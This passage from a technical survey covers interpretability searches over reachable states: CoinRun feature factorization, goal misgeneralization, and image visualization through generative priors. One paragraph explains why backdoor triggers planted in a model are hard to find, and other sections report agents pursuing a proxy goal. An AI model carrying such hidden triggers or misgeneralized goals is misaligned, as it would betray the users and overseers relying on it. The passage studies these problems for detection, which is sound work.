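Unreachable states can also provide evidence that a network has learned something general. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They then trained a second network to infer the board from the first one's activations, and adjusted those activations until the inferred board changed on one square. If the first network uses an internal representation of the board to predict moves, its predictions should change to match the new board. The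 adjustment reduced the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that legal play can produce, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 that it cannot. The impossible boards made the test stricter because the network could not have memorised what to do on them. However, because the researchers edited activations, the experiment does not show that any list of moves would put the network in such a state. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and concluded that they also learn the layout of the board.

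### Agents with memory

Many agents choose an action from everything they have observed and done so far. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) defines the policy of such an agent as a rule that assigns a probability to each action given a history,

*h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. What has to be reachable is then the whole history, and the threshold *α* needs care. If ten observations are equally likely at every step, any particular history of 20 steps has a probability of at most 1 in 10^20, and a fixed *α* would soon exclude them all. Weltevrede and colleagues count a state as reachable if some sequence of actions gives it any probability above zero. That version works for long histories, but it doesn't distinguish likely ones from freak ones.

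A recurrent network summarises the history in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Suppose a robot sees a green or a red lamp and then goes down a corridor to a junction, which has carpet if the lamp was green and tiles if it was red. The robot can remember either colour and can see either floor, but only two of the four combinations occur. If a search adjusts the hidden state and the camera image separately, its result may describe what the robot does when it remembers green and sees tiles, a combination that never occurs.

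Reachable hidden states are also sparse. With 2 actions and 10 possible observations, there are at most 20³ = 8,000 three-step histories from a fixed start, and a deterministic network maps each to one hidden state. Almost all possible hidden-state vectors therefore correspond to no three-step history. The safe way to get a reachable state is to choose a history and run the agent through it.

Reusing hidden states from recordings is less safe if the network has been trained further since, because the current version might not produce the same states from the same observations. Kapturowski and colleagues studied this problem, which they call recurrent state staleness, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. Edits in the middle of a game also create histories that play cannot produce, and Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated edits would not work well on recurrent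 agents, which can remember what came before.

In planning research, the precise counterpart to the hidden state is a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the agent might be in, given its history. Hsu, Lee and Rong define the reachable beliefs as those that can follow from a given starting belief. They proved that the time needed to find a nearly optimal plan grows only polynomially with the number of small regions needed to cover that set. *Accelerating Point-Based POMDP Algorithms through Successive Approximations of the Optimal Reachable Space* presents their planning algorithm SARSOP, which concentrates on beliefs that an optimal policy would reach, the counterpart of on-policy states.

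For a language model, the history is the text so far, including the model's own replies. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) showed that a text and a hidden state can each be possible on their own but impossible together. The researchers asked a Llama model to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer, which nobody had. They then replaced the numbers the model had stored for the user's question with those from a different question, leaving the visible text unchanged. In all eight subjects they tried, there was at least one point where this replacement made the model wrongly report that its answer was not its own.

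A replayed conversation can be off-policy even without such edits, if it contains replies that the model would rarely give. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted answers that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences. When asked, the model identified 9% to 35% of these as not its own, depending on how they were inserted, and it never misidentified an unaltered answer as inserted. It also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. A model may therefore behave differently after such a history than after one it wrote itself.

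### Novel situations

The main objection to restricting a search is that it may exclude the failures that matter most. Researchers often build the permitted set from training data because they have it, but a situation may be dangerous because it is absent from that data. Witty and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has trained on ordinary roads and then encounters a freshly paved one.

Weltevrede and colleagues show how this can happen even when the search covers every state reachable from the training starts. Their agent had to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid from four starts, each with its own background colour. Along the best routes, the colour alone determined the right move. An agent trained in the standard way mastered these four tasks but did not reliably solve the same task on a new colour. No action changes the background, so the new colour is unreachable from the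 training starts, yet a deployed agent could see it in its first frame. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* notes that a policy optimal in all reachable states is guaranteed to do well from any reachable start. Outside that set, its performance can be arbitrarily bad.

*Adversarial Policies* shows the same weakness of recorded data. The victims' activations were quite different against unusual opponents than against normal ones. A search limited to recordings of normal matches would have missed the unusual opponents' movements, although the rules allowed all of them.

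Defenders of restriction can reply that the set should be defined by the states that can arise from the starting states, rules and actors in deployment, rather than by the training data. If deployment can start with new background colours, the search may use them. If an opponent may move as it likes, the search may use all its legal movements, however strange they look. The search can then find new failures and still leave out pixel noise.

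This answers the objection only as far as someone can describe the deployment environment. A team that did not think of fresh paving when it collected training data may not think of it when it lists the starting conditions either. For altered boards, Witty and colleagues recommend choosing changes that match the variation expected in deployment, which requires the same foresight. When the description is uncertain, it is usually safer to make the set too wide than too narrow, because a researcher who finds a suspicious failure can still look for a trajectory that reaches it, but the search cannot show her a failure outside the set. However, a very wide set lets the impossible inputs back in, and the search may return little else.

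Rare triggers that someone has planted in a model are even harder to find. The model behaves normally until a particular phrase or image appears, then does what that person intended. If users may type anything, the permitted set includes the phrase, but that does little to help find it. There are about 140 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, and the model may show no sign of the trigger until the whole string is right. Keeping the search close to ordinary text can make the trigger even harder to find, since ordinary text may never contain the phrase. A probability threshold can also exclude the phrase, because it may be extremely rare among ordinary users even if the one person who knows it is certain to use it. To count the phrase as likely, an evaluator has to include that person among the actors, and she may not know that such a person exists.

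## Starting from states the agent has visited

The simplest way to keep a search within reachable states is to let the agent act, record what it observes, and search only the recording. Every recorded observation is reachable because it has already occurred. If the recording includes the starting state and the actions, it also contains the trajectory that led to each observation. No other constraint is as tight, so recorded examples are the natural baseline for methods that generate new inputs.

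Activation maximization on the CoinRun agent produced only clouds of colour. The researchers who had trained the agent then used recorded frames instead, and found features in the same network that responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies and the edges of boxes.

### From recorded frames to features

The researchers sampled a few thousand widely spaced frames from the agent's play, ran each one through the network, and collected the activations in the third of its five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer repeats the same units at every position of a grid laid over the image. Each set of repeated units is a channel, and this layer has 32, so every position in every frame has a list of 32 activations.

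They put these lists into a table *V*, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates the table as the product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

*V* ≈ *WH*

Each row of *H* is a feature, meaning a fixed mixture of channels. Each row of *W* gives the amount of every feature at one position. The invented example below has three channels and two features, P = (2, 1, 0) and Q = (0, 1, 3).

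| Patch of screen | Channels 1, 2, 3 | Amount of P | Amount of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a coin | 6, 3, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B: part of a coin | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: a buzzsaw | 0, 2, 6 | 0 | 2 |
| D: part of each | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |

Channel 2 responds to both objects, so the patches that activate it most strongly include both coins and saws. The amounts of P and Q separate the two objects. The answer is definite here because negative numbers are not allowed. Any mixture of *a* parts P and *b* parts Q equals (2*a*, *a* + *b*, 3*b*), which has a negative entry if *a* or *b* is negative. Every permitted feature therefore lies between P and Q, and only P and Q, perhaps rescaled, can reproduce all four rows. If negative numbers were allowed, P + Q and P − Q would fit equally well. Real activations fit only approximately and may allow more than one factorization.

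For each feature, the researchers displayed the patches of screen where it was strongest, limiting how many came from any one position. They then labelled the features by hand. Some labels were simple, such as "coin", while others were more complicated, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

Finally, they repeated the selection separately for each screen position, taking the patch from the frame with the strongest response there, and assembled the patches into a single picture. A feature can respond to unrelated things in different places, because the agent always appears in the centre of a CoinRun frame and, in their version of the game, the shade of two small squares at the top left shows its speed. For the coin feature, the picture showed coins on the right and almost nothing on the left, where coins never appear. It also showed white squares at the top left, which mean the agent is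 moving right at full speed.

The procedure worked even better on attributions than on activations. The network outputs a value estimate, roughly the predicted chance that the agent will get the coin, and the attributions measure how much each activation contributes to that estimate. Factoring the attributions finds features that affect the estimate and omits those that are only active.

### Removing a feature

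Strong patches suggest what a feature responds to but not whether the agent uses it. To find out, the researchers removed two features and let the agent play. If *v* is the feature's mixture of channels, the edit changes the activations *a* at each position to

*a* − (*a*·*v* / ‖*v*‖²) *v*

before the next layer receives them. Removing one feature this way can disturb another. In the example, removing P changes patch C from (0, 2, 6) to (−0.8, 1.6, 6), although C contains no P, because P and Q share channel 2. The CoinRun features nearly coincided with single channels, so they overlapped little.

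The researchers tested each version on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

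Each edit mainly increased the failures it was expected to increase. The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies in the third row is less surprising than it looks, since enemies can change direction. These results are much stronger evidence for the labels than the patches are, because they show what the agent does.

The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It increased failures by 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did, and repeated edits could not raise that figure above about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which did not show up in the strongest patches for this feature.

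The researchers also searched recorded play for mistakes, looking for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate had implied. In one frame, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall resembled a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the agent, crouching against a mottled background, resembled a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, but because they came from recorded play, they certainly occur there, which a search over pixels could not have guaranteed.

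### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers easily found recognisable features only in the third layer. Earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised combinations of colours, and later ones mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher. The third layer detects objects, and CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from level to level. The game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules.

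This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis: a network usually forms features that people can interpret at some level of abstraction if, and only if, its training varies enough at that level. A network that can succeed by memorising does not need general features, which are the ones people can recognise. The researchers expect varied training to produce interpretable features often but not always, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

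They tested the idea with seven different numbers of training levels, training two networks for each. Two of the researchers then independently judged eight features of every network, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table gives averages, with the lowest and highest of the four scores in brackets.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
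|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 67% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% (70–96%) |

The trend is clear, but the scores are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could also partly guess how many levels a network was trained on, because the value estimate rises more smoothly in a network that has memorised how long a level takes. They stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which could have biased the result. The researchers call the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

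If the hypothesis is right, recorded examples are least helpful for agents with narrow training. They may also be ambiguous about anything that did not vary in training, such as the coin's position in CoinRun, which stayed the same even across 100,000 levels.

### The coin the agent ignores

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The original game never produces such levels, so these are unreachable valid states. They make it possible to distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end, which look identical in ordinary play.

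Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how little the coin mattered in *CoinRun*. Across 50,000 levels with moved coins, a normally trained agent collected the coin in 59.13%, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The difference may just reflect the agent's skill at staying alive. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some small effect.

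The network with the clear coin feature behaved the same way. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran the published network on levels with moved coins, and it ignored every coin it did not happen to run into. Its coin feature had raised the value estimate in ordinary levels, and someone looking at the patches and attributions could easily have concluded that the agent was pursuing coins.

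One reason this inference fails is that the policy, a separate output of the network from the value estimate, chooses the actions. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. Their agent's value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value estimate also had little to do with coins. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, it was much higher near the end, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

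jbkjr and Langosco also repeated the feature analysis on frames with moved coins. Where the original analysis had found one clear coin feature, they found several that combined coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. Jacob Hilton, one of the original CoinRun researchers, agreed in a comment that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised problems with this part of the analysis. The published network had trained on the version of the game with speed squares, and the modified levels came from a version without them, so the frames were unfamiliar in more ways than intended. jbkjr and Langosco had also used the modified levels both to choose the features and to measure their effects. The old coin feature might still have had an effect, but one too weak for the analysis to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring their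 effects on the modified ones.

Hilton also pointed out that choosing the most extreme examples can exaggerate a minor cause. Suppose a feature's activation rises by 10 when the end wall is in view and by 1 when a coin is. Frames with both score 11 and frames with only the wall score 10, so the strongest examples may all contain a coin even though the wall accounts for 10 of the 11. Hilton thought something similar had happened with the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature. All its displayed examples contained buzzsaws, but during play it often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

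A little variety in training changes the agent's behaviour considerably. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

### Recorded and synthetic images compared

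Most direct comparisons of recorded and synthetic examples use networks that process photographs. In the two-photograph test from Borowski's *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people scored 92% with recorded examples and 82% with synthetic ones. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this may be because synthetic images take a different path through most of the network. In the test of causal understanding from *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), people scored about 67% with either kind of example and 60% with none.

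Work from 2026 concentrates on what the strongest real examples fail to separate. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as many features of which only a few are active at once. They gave a language model examples for a feature and asked it which of two similar new photographs activated the feature more. Some examples were synthetic: the researchers strengthened or weakened the feature inside the network and converted the result back into an image. For one set of features from bird photographs, the scores were:

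| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Strongest real images | 66.3% |
| Strongest real images and synthetic ones | 68.2% |
| Strongest and weakest real images | 73.0% |
| All of these | 74.8% |

Real images with low activations helped more than synthetic ones and were very easy to find. Synthetic images still added some benefit in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network, but they aren't fully reliable, since changing a single feature moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

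Context is a common source of error in describing features. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, had a language model describe features either from the images that activated them most strongly or from a blank image with the feature added inside the network, a technique called steering. They examined the 300 features for which steering had the largest advantage or disadvantage on one measure. In one network, the model described 41.7% of these as background when using steering but as animals when using the strongest images. Hiding the parts of each image that did not activate the feature reduced this to 6.3%. These features were not a random sample, and steering alone was worse than real images on most measures. Combining the two methods gave the best descriptions overall.

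The small patches in the CoinRun study give some protection against this kind of error, but they also hide context that may matter. Another safeguard is to test a description on images that were not used to write it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drew possible concepts from the images that activated a unit most strongly, then generated new images of each concept. For one unit, "curly dense coat" passed with an activation rate of 0.98, while the equally plausible "small round beards" scored only 0.26. In one network, the new method's concepts activated their units 86% of the time, compared with 45% to 58% for concepts from earlier methods. Part of that gain arises because the method discards concepts that fail the same kind of test.

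*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) recommends checking a description against a unit's activations on all inputs. A description that fits the strongest examples may not fit weaker ones, and some inputs that match the description may not activate the unit at all. For an agent, this check requires only more frames from the same recording.

### What a recording leaves out

Searching a recording can only find states that the recording contains. If a situation occurs in one frame in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 frames misses it with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. A sample needs about 30,000 frames to include it with 95% probability. Off-policy states may never appear however long the agent plays, although recordings of other players can supply some of them. More data also brings diminishing returns for ordinary features. In the study by Ferrando and colleagues, descriptions based on the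 strongest images improved more slowly once the collection exceeded about 15,000 images.

The strongest examples also cannot show which features suppress a unit. A CoinRun unit might be active on clear ground and inactive when an enemy is there, but its strongest patches would show only ground. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) built a small network with an output that responds to rightward motion unless there is also leftward motion. The strongest examples showed the rightward motion, but the effect of leftward motion was visible only in the inputs that lowered the output most. Finding those inputs requires the values from before the network sets negative ones to zero, as most image networks do after each layer. Non-negative factorization of ordinary activations uses the values after that step, so it loses the same information.

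Causes that always occur together are harder to separate, because a longer recording does not help. Suppose the coin and the end wall always come into view together, and the value estimate then rises by 2 percentage points. The network may add 1 point for each, or it may add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions give the same estimate in every recorded frame. A coin without a wall would raise the estimate by 1 point in the first version and 3 in the second, but ordinary play never produces that frame, so someone has to create it.

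## Searching images through a generative prior

Activation maximization can create images that no recording contains, but to get more than noise, researchers have to keep the search close to real images. Some methods fix only a few statistics of the image, while others search only among the outputs of a generative model. Stricter limits give more realistic images but make it harder to tell which details a unit responds to. Nearly all of this work concerns networks that process photographs.

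### Fixing the spatial frequencies

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions. Each wave has a strength, called its magnitude, and a position, called its phase. Broad waves form large areas of light and shade, and narrow ones form edges and fine texture. Fel and colleagues found that visualizations of a modern classifier have much stronger narrow waves than photographs do, which makes the visualizations look noisy.

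Their method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

*φ*\* = argmax E_*τ*[*f*(*τ*(*F*⁻¹(*r e*^(i*φ*))))], with *r* = E[|*F*(*x*)|] over photographs *x*

Here *F* converts an image into waves and *F*⁻¹ converts them back. The magnitudes are in *r* and the phases are in *φ*. The function *τ* crops the image at random and adds noise. At each step, the method builds an image from the current phases, applies *τ*, computes the activation *f* and moves every phase a little in the direction that raises *f*. Because people recognise objects mainly by phase, the search can still produce recognisable images.

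In the 5×5 grid, an image with one white pixel has the same wave magnitudes wherever the agent is, so only the phases encode its position. Fixing the magnitudes therefore excludes none of the 25 valid images and reduces the search from 25 free pixel values to 12 free phases. But only 25 settings of those phases produce an image with exactly one agent, and the rest produce images that match no state.

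Fel and colleagues tested MACO by asking 174 people which of two copies of a photograph, each with different parts hidden, activated a unit more. MACO's visualizations of the unit helped significantly compared with no images, but images from an older frequency-based method did not. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies MACO to the units that contribute to a classifier's prediction.

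Realism has drawbacks even with this mild constraint. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and noise, the target output rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs. They also warn that a visualization may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to reveal a feature the network uses by mistake.

### Matching the activations of real images

Görgün and colleagues stopped maximizing the unit's activation altogether. Their method, VITAL, starts with a set of reference images. For a unit that stands for a class, these are 50 photographs of the class, and for a unit inside the network they are the image patches that activate it most. The method then adjusts a generated image *x* until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references. It minimizes

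*L*(*x*) = Σ_*l* (1/*n*_*l*) Σ_*i* (*z*_*i* − *z*_*i*^ref)² + *α*₁TV(*x*) + *α*₂‖*x*‖

where *l* runs over the layers, *z*_*i* is one of the *n*_*l* activations in a layer, and *z*_*i*^ref is the reference value of the same rank in the same channel. The last two terms are small penalties on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and on large pixel values.

Suppose one channel has activations of 9, 8 and 1 at three positions of the generated image. In two reference photographs its activations, from highest to lowest, are 7, 1, 0 and 5, 1, 0, which average 6, 1, 0. VITAL compares activations of the same rank, so the differences are 3, 7 and 1. The next step pushes the second activation down the most, because the references contain one strong response and the generated image contains two. Maximizing the channel would have raised all three activations. VITAL therefore avoids the repeated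 patterns common in other visualizations. But matching by rank ignores position, and some of its images have an unrealistic structure.

Photographs that activate a unit also share irrelevant details, such as the grass around a bird's beak. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit.

In the first of two human studies, 58 people rated visualizations and described some in their own words. The median similarity in meaning between these descriptions and the true class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for other methods. In the second study, 42 people took a test like MACO's. With VITAL they chose correctly 100% of the time for four class units and 95% for nine inner units, compared with 93% and 89% for MACO. These are good results, though they come from few units.

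The references may account for part of the success, since an image made to resemble photographs of a class in several layers is likely to be recognisable as that class. For the same reason, a VITAL image would probably do well on the layer-by-layer similarity check that ordinary visualizations failed. Görgün and colleagues tested the influence of the references by adding 20 unrelated photographs to the set. CLIP, a separate network, then recognised 47% of the visualizations, down from 67%. The network under study still classified 99.9% of the visualizations correctly, so its response is weak evidence that the details of a picture are right.

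### Searching a generator's codes

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, restricted the search to images that a generator can draw. A generator *G* is a network that turns a list of numbers, the code *h*, into an image. Theirs had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations in one layer of the classifier CaffeNet, and to make the results hard for another network to distinguish from photographs. The search maximizes

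*f*(*G*(*h*)) − *λ*‖*h*‖²

with *λ* = 0.005. In one step, the generator draws *x* = *G*(*h*), the network under study computes *f*(*x*), and the gradient passes back through both networks to the code:

*h* ← *h* + *η*[*J*ᵀ∇*f*(*x*) − 2*λh*]

The matrix *J* records how much each pixel changes with each number in the code. The method then clips every number in the code to a range based on the codes of real photographs. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

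For the braking controller that computes 11*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, a free search moves toward sensor readings that never occur together. A generator that has learned that the sensors agree produces both readings from one number, *h*, so *G*(*h*) = (*h*, *h*). The gradient with respect to *h* is then 11 − 10 = 1, and the search ends at a normal maximum output of 1. If the generator instead sets the second reading 10% too low, the gradient is 11 − 9 = 2 and the maximum output doubles. A search can therefore exploit even small errors in a prior. Even with a perfect generator, the search will never show what happens when a sensor fails.

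The main objection to learned generators is that they add details of their own. Suppose a unit responds only to beaks. A generator trained on photographs of whole birds will probably draw the rest of the bird too, and a viewer may conclude that the unit detects birds. Fel and colleagues avoided learned priors because they consider it impossible to separate the network's contribution from the generator's.

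Nguyen and colleagues had already tested how much their generator biased the visualizations. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. For the first, they cut the altered photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces; for the second, they swapped the colour channels; and for the third, they blurred the images. Although the generator had learned only from ordinary photographs, the visualizations for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details.

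This is good evidence that a unit with a strong preference can override the prior, although the researchers judged the images by eye. It doesn't show what happens when the unit has no preference about a feature. For example, feathers don't lower a beak detector's activation, so nothing in the search removes them.

The generator's origin also affects image quality, which was best when the network under study was CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for ResNet-50. If one network produces clearer images than another, it may therefore only be because it is more like CaffeNet.

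### Steering a diffusion model

Most current work uses diffusion models, which learn to estimate the noise in a noisy image. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) steered these steps with networks that predict how neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to images.

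Such a network has learned from clean images and may respond unpredictably to noisy ones. At each step, the method therefore first estimates the clean image:

*x̄*₀ = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *ᾱ*) *ε*) / √*ᾱ*

where *x*ₜ is the current image, *ε* is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, and *ᾱ* sets how much of the clean image remains. The method then computes the activation of this estimate and changes the noise estimate to

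*ε*′ = *ε* − *λ*∇*f*(*x̄*₀)

where the gradient is with respect to *x*ₜ, scaled to length 1. Finally, it uses *ε*′ to produce a slightly less noisy image, and repeats.

For a single pixel with *x*ₜ = 1, *ᾱ* = 0.64 and *ε* = 0.6, the estimated clean value is (1 − 0.6 × 0.6)/0.8 = 0.8. If a brighter pixel would raise the activation and *λ*∇*f* is 0.2, the noise estimate falls to 0.4 and the clean value rises to (1 − 0.6 × 0.4)/0.8 = 0.95. The diffusion model then estimates the noise again from the new image, so it can counteract changes that look unnatural.

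The scale *λ* sets the balance between the two influences. Raising it increased the predicted responses until they levelled off or fell, while lowering it made the images more natural. At the settings chosen for maximum response, the method failed to produce a satisfactory image for 3 of 90 neurons in one of the two types of network.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain what this balance should achieve. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of an image under the prior, the ideal search draws images from

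*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(*βf*(*x*))

This distribution is the closest to *p*, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, of all distributions with the same average activation. A made-up example with three kinds of image shows the effect of *β*. Grass has prior probability 0.9 and activation 0, a ball has probability 0.1 and activation 2, and a strange pattern has probability 10⁻¹² and activation 10.

| *β* | Grass | Ball | Strange pattern |
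|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 14% | 86% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 2% | 78% | 21% |
| 4 | almost 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At low values the samples mostly show what is common, and at high values the search overrides the prior. The useful range is in between and depends on how strongly the strange pattern activates the unit, which nobody knows in advance.

Exact sampling from *q* requires a correction that is usually impossible to compute, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it with the gradient at the estimated clean image, much as Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did. They compared their method with MACO and with a method that steers a diffusion model through its text prompt, on 100 features of the image network DINOv3. They adjusted all three to reach similar activations. Four people who did not know which method had made which images rated, from 1 to 4,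 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. The new method averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and the prompt method 1.95. The raters differed a lot. One gave the new method 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The ratings measure only clarity, so a highly rated set may still show the wrong concept.

Searching through text prompts is more restrictive, because the search can reach only what a prompt can describe. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimizes the words of the prompt, which makes the result easy to read. When Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on a DINOv3 feature that seemed to respond to wing-like patterns, the best image it produced reached an activation of only 1.4, compared with about 15 for other methods. They suggest that prompts suit a classifier's named classes better than internal features, many of which have no name.

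### From features back to images

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) starts from a complete set of activations instead of a single unit. The activations come from the classifier's last layer that still keeps track of position, and the method learns to generate images that would produce roughly the same ones. In one training step, the classifier computes this layer's activations for a photograph, and the method adds noise to the photograph. A diffusion model with a trainable add-on then estimates the noise, with the activations as an extra input. Training adjusts the add-on to reduce the error and leaves the diffusion model unchanged.

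Once trained, the method needs no gradient from the classifier. The generation steps do not check whether the image has the required activations, so the researchers ran the classifier on the generated images. The median cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations was 0.61 for the ConvNeXt classifier and 0.40 for ResNet-50, where 1 means that the activations point in the same direction.

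Neukirch and colleagues also report that ResNet-50's top prediction for the original photograph was among its top five for the reconstruction in 87% of cases. But when the diffusion model had only a class name in a prompt, that class was among ResNet-50's top five predictions for 89% of the generated images. A matching class is therefore weak evidence that the finer details of a reconstruction come from the activations.

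Comparing two generated images deals better with the prior's contribution, because details that the prior adds to both largely cancel out. The researchers weakened one concept in the activations to a quarter of its strength, then generated images from the original and edited activations using the same random numbers. They repeated this five times and took the median difference at each pixel. For photographs of the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, the differences for three concepts marked the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. The method may still be unreliable when edited activations are unlike those it trained on.

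### Separating the unit from the prior

Zhou and colleagues steered a diffusion model toward a feature and also toward a fixed text description, giving the description increasing weight. Across the four images they show, the content changed considerably while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Many pictures can therefore produce a high activation, and something other than the feature has to determine which one appears.

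Changing the prior can show what it contributes. If a unit's picture shows grass with one generator and sand with another, the background probably comes from the generators. Agreement is less informative when both generators were trained on the same photographs, because they may share the same biases. The strength of the prior is easier to vary. When Pierzchlewicz and colleagues lowered *λ*, the images became more natural but kept the features that the neuron responded to. Details that appear only when the prior is strong are more suspect.

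A comparison with random units also takes little work. A researcher can run the same search, with the same starting noise, for units chosen at random. If grass appears in eight of ten pictures for the unit of interest and in one of ten for random units, the unit probably has something to do with grass. The pictures provide no evidence of that if grass is just as common for the random units.

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) generated images that maximize a unit's activation and images that minimize it. This linked sand to a unit that contributed to the class "fiddler crab". Their generated images also suggested that a classifier based on CLIP would label a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon" and a waffle as a "waffle iron". They then searched a large collection of real photographs for such scenes, and the classifier made the same mistakes. This check is the most convincing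 of these tests because the final evidence does not depend on the generator.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues generated images using one model of monkey neurons and tested them on a differently built model of the same neurons. Images from guided diffusion activated the second model more than images from ordinary gradient ascent did, with averages of 6.53 and 5.51, respectively, and 5.50 and 4.42 when the models swapped roles. This is encouraging for studying the neurons, although nobody has tried these images on the monkeys themselves. For someone studying the network, however, its peculiarities are part of the answer, and a prior that removes them may hide a fault.

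### Plausible photographs and reachable states

An image can pass all of these tests and still be impossible for a particular agent. A prior learned from photographs estimates how likely an image is among photographs, while reachability depends on the agent's starting states, its actions and the rules of its environment. For example, a picture of a motorway can be convincing even if a warehouse robot could never drive onto one. The prior may also assign low probability to states that do occur, such as the Atari frames with missing objects.

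Matching the prior to the environment, for example by training a generator on the agent's own states, solves only part of the problem. A generator that produces only valid states can still produce some that the agent can't reach, as in the 5×5 grid.

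## Searching the latent space of a model of the agent's states

A generative model trained only on frames from an agent's own environment does not learn to draw scenes from elsewhere, such as motorways for a warehouse robot. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) trained such models for 50 Atari games and a driving simulator, then searched each model's latent space for frames to which an agent assigned unusually high or low values.

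They turned to state models because activation maximization had failed. They had tried penalizing abrupt differences between pixels, blurring the image, and randomly shifting, rotating, scaling and cropping it, but every variant produced images far from any frame of the game. They suspect that the agents' features are too simple to reconstruct a frame from, which fits the CoinRun researchers' later explanation that such agents rely on visual shortcuts.

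### Training the state model

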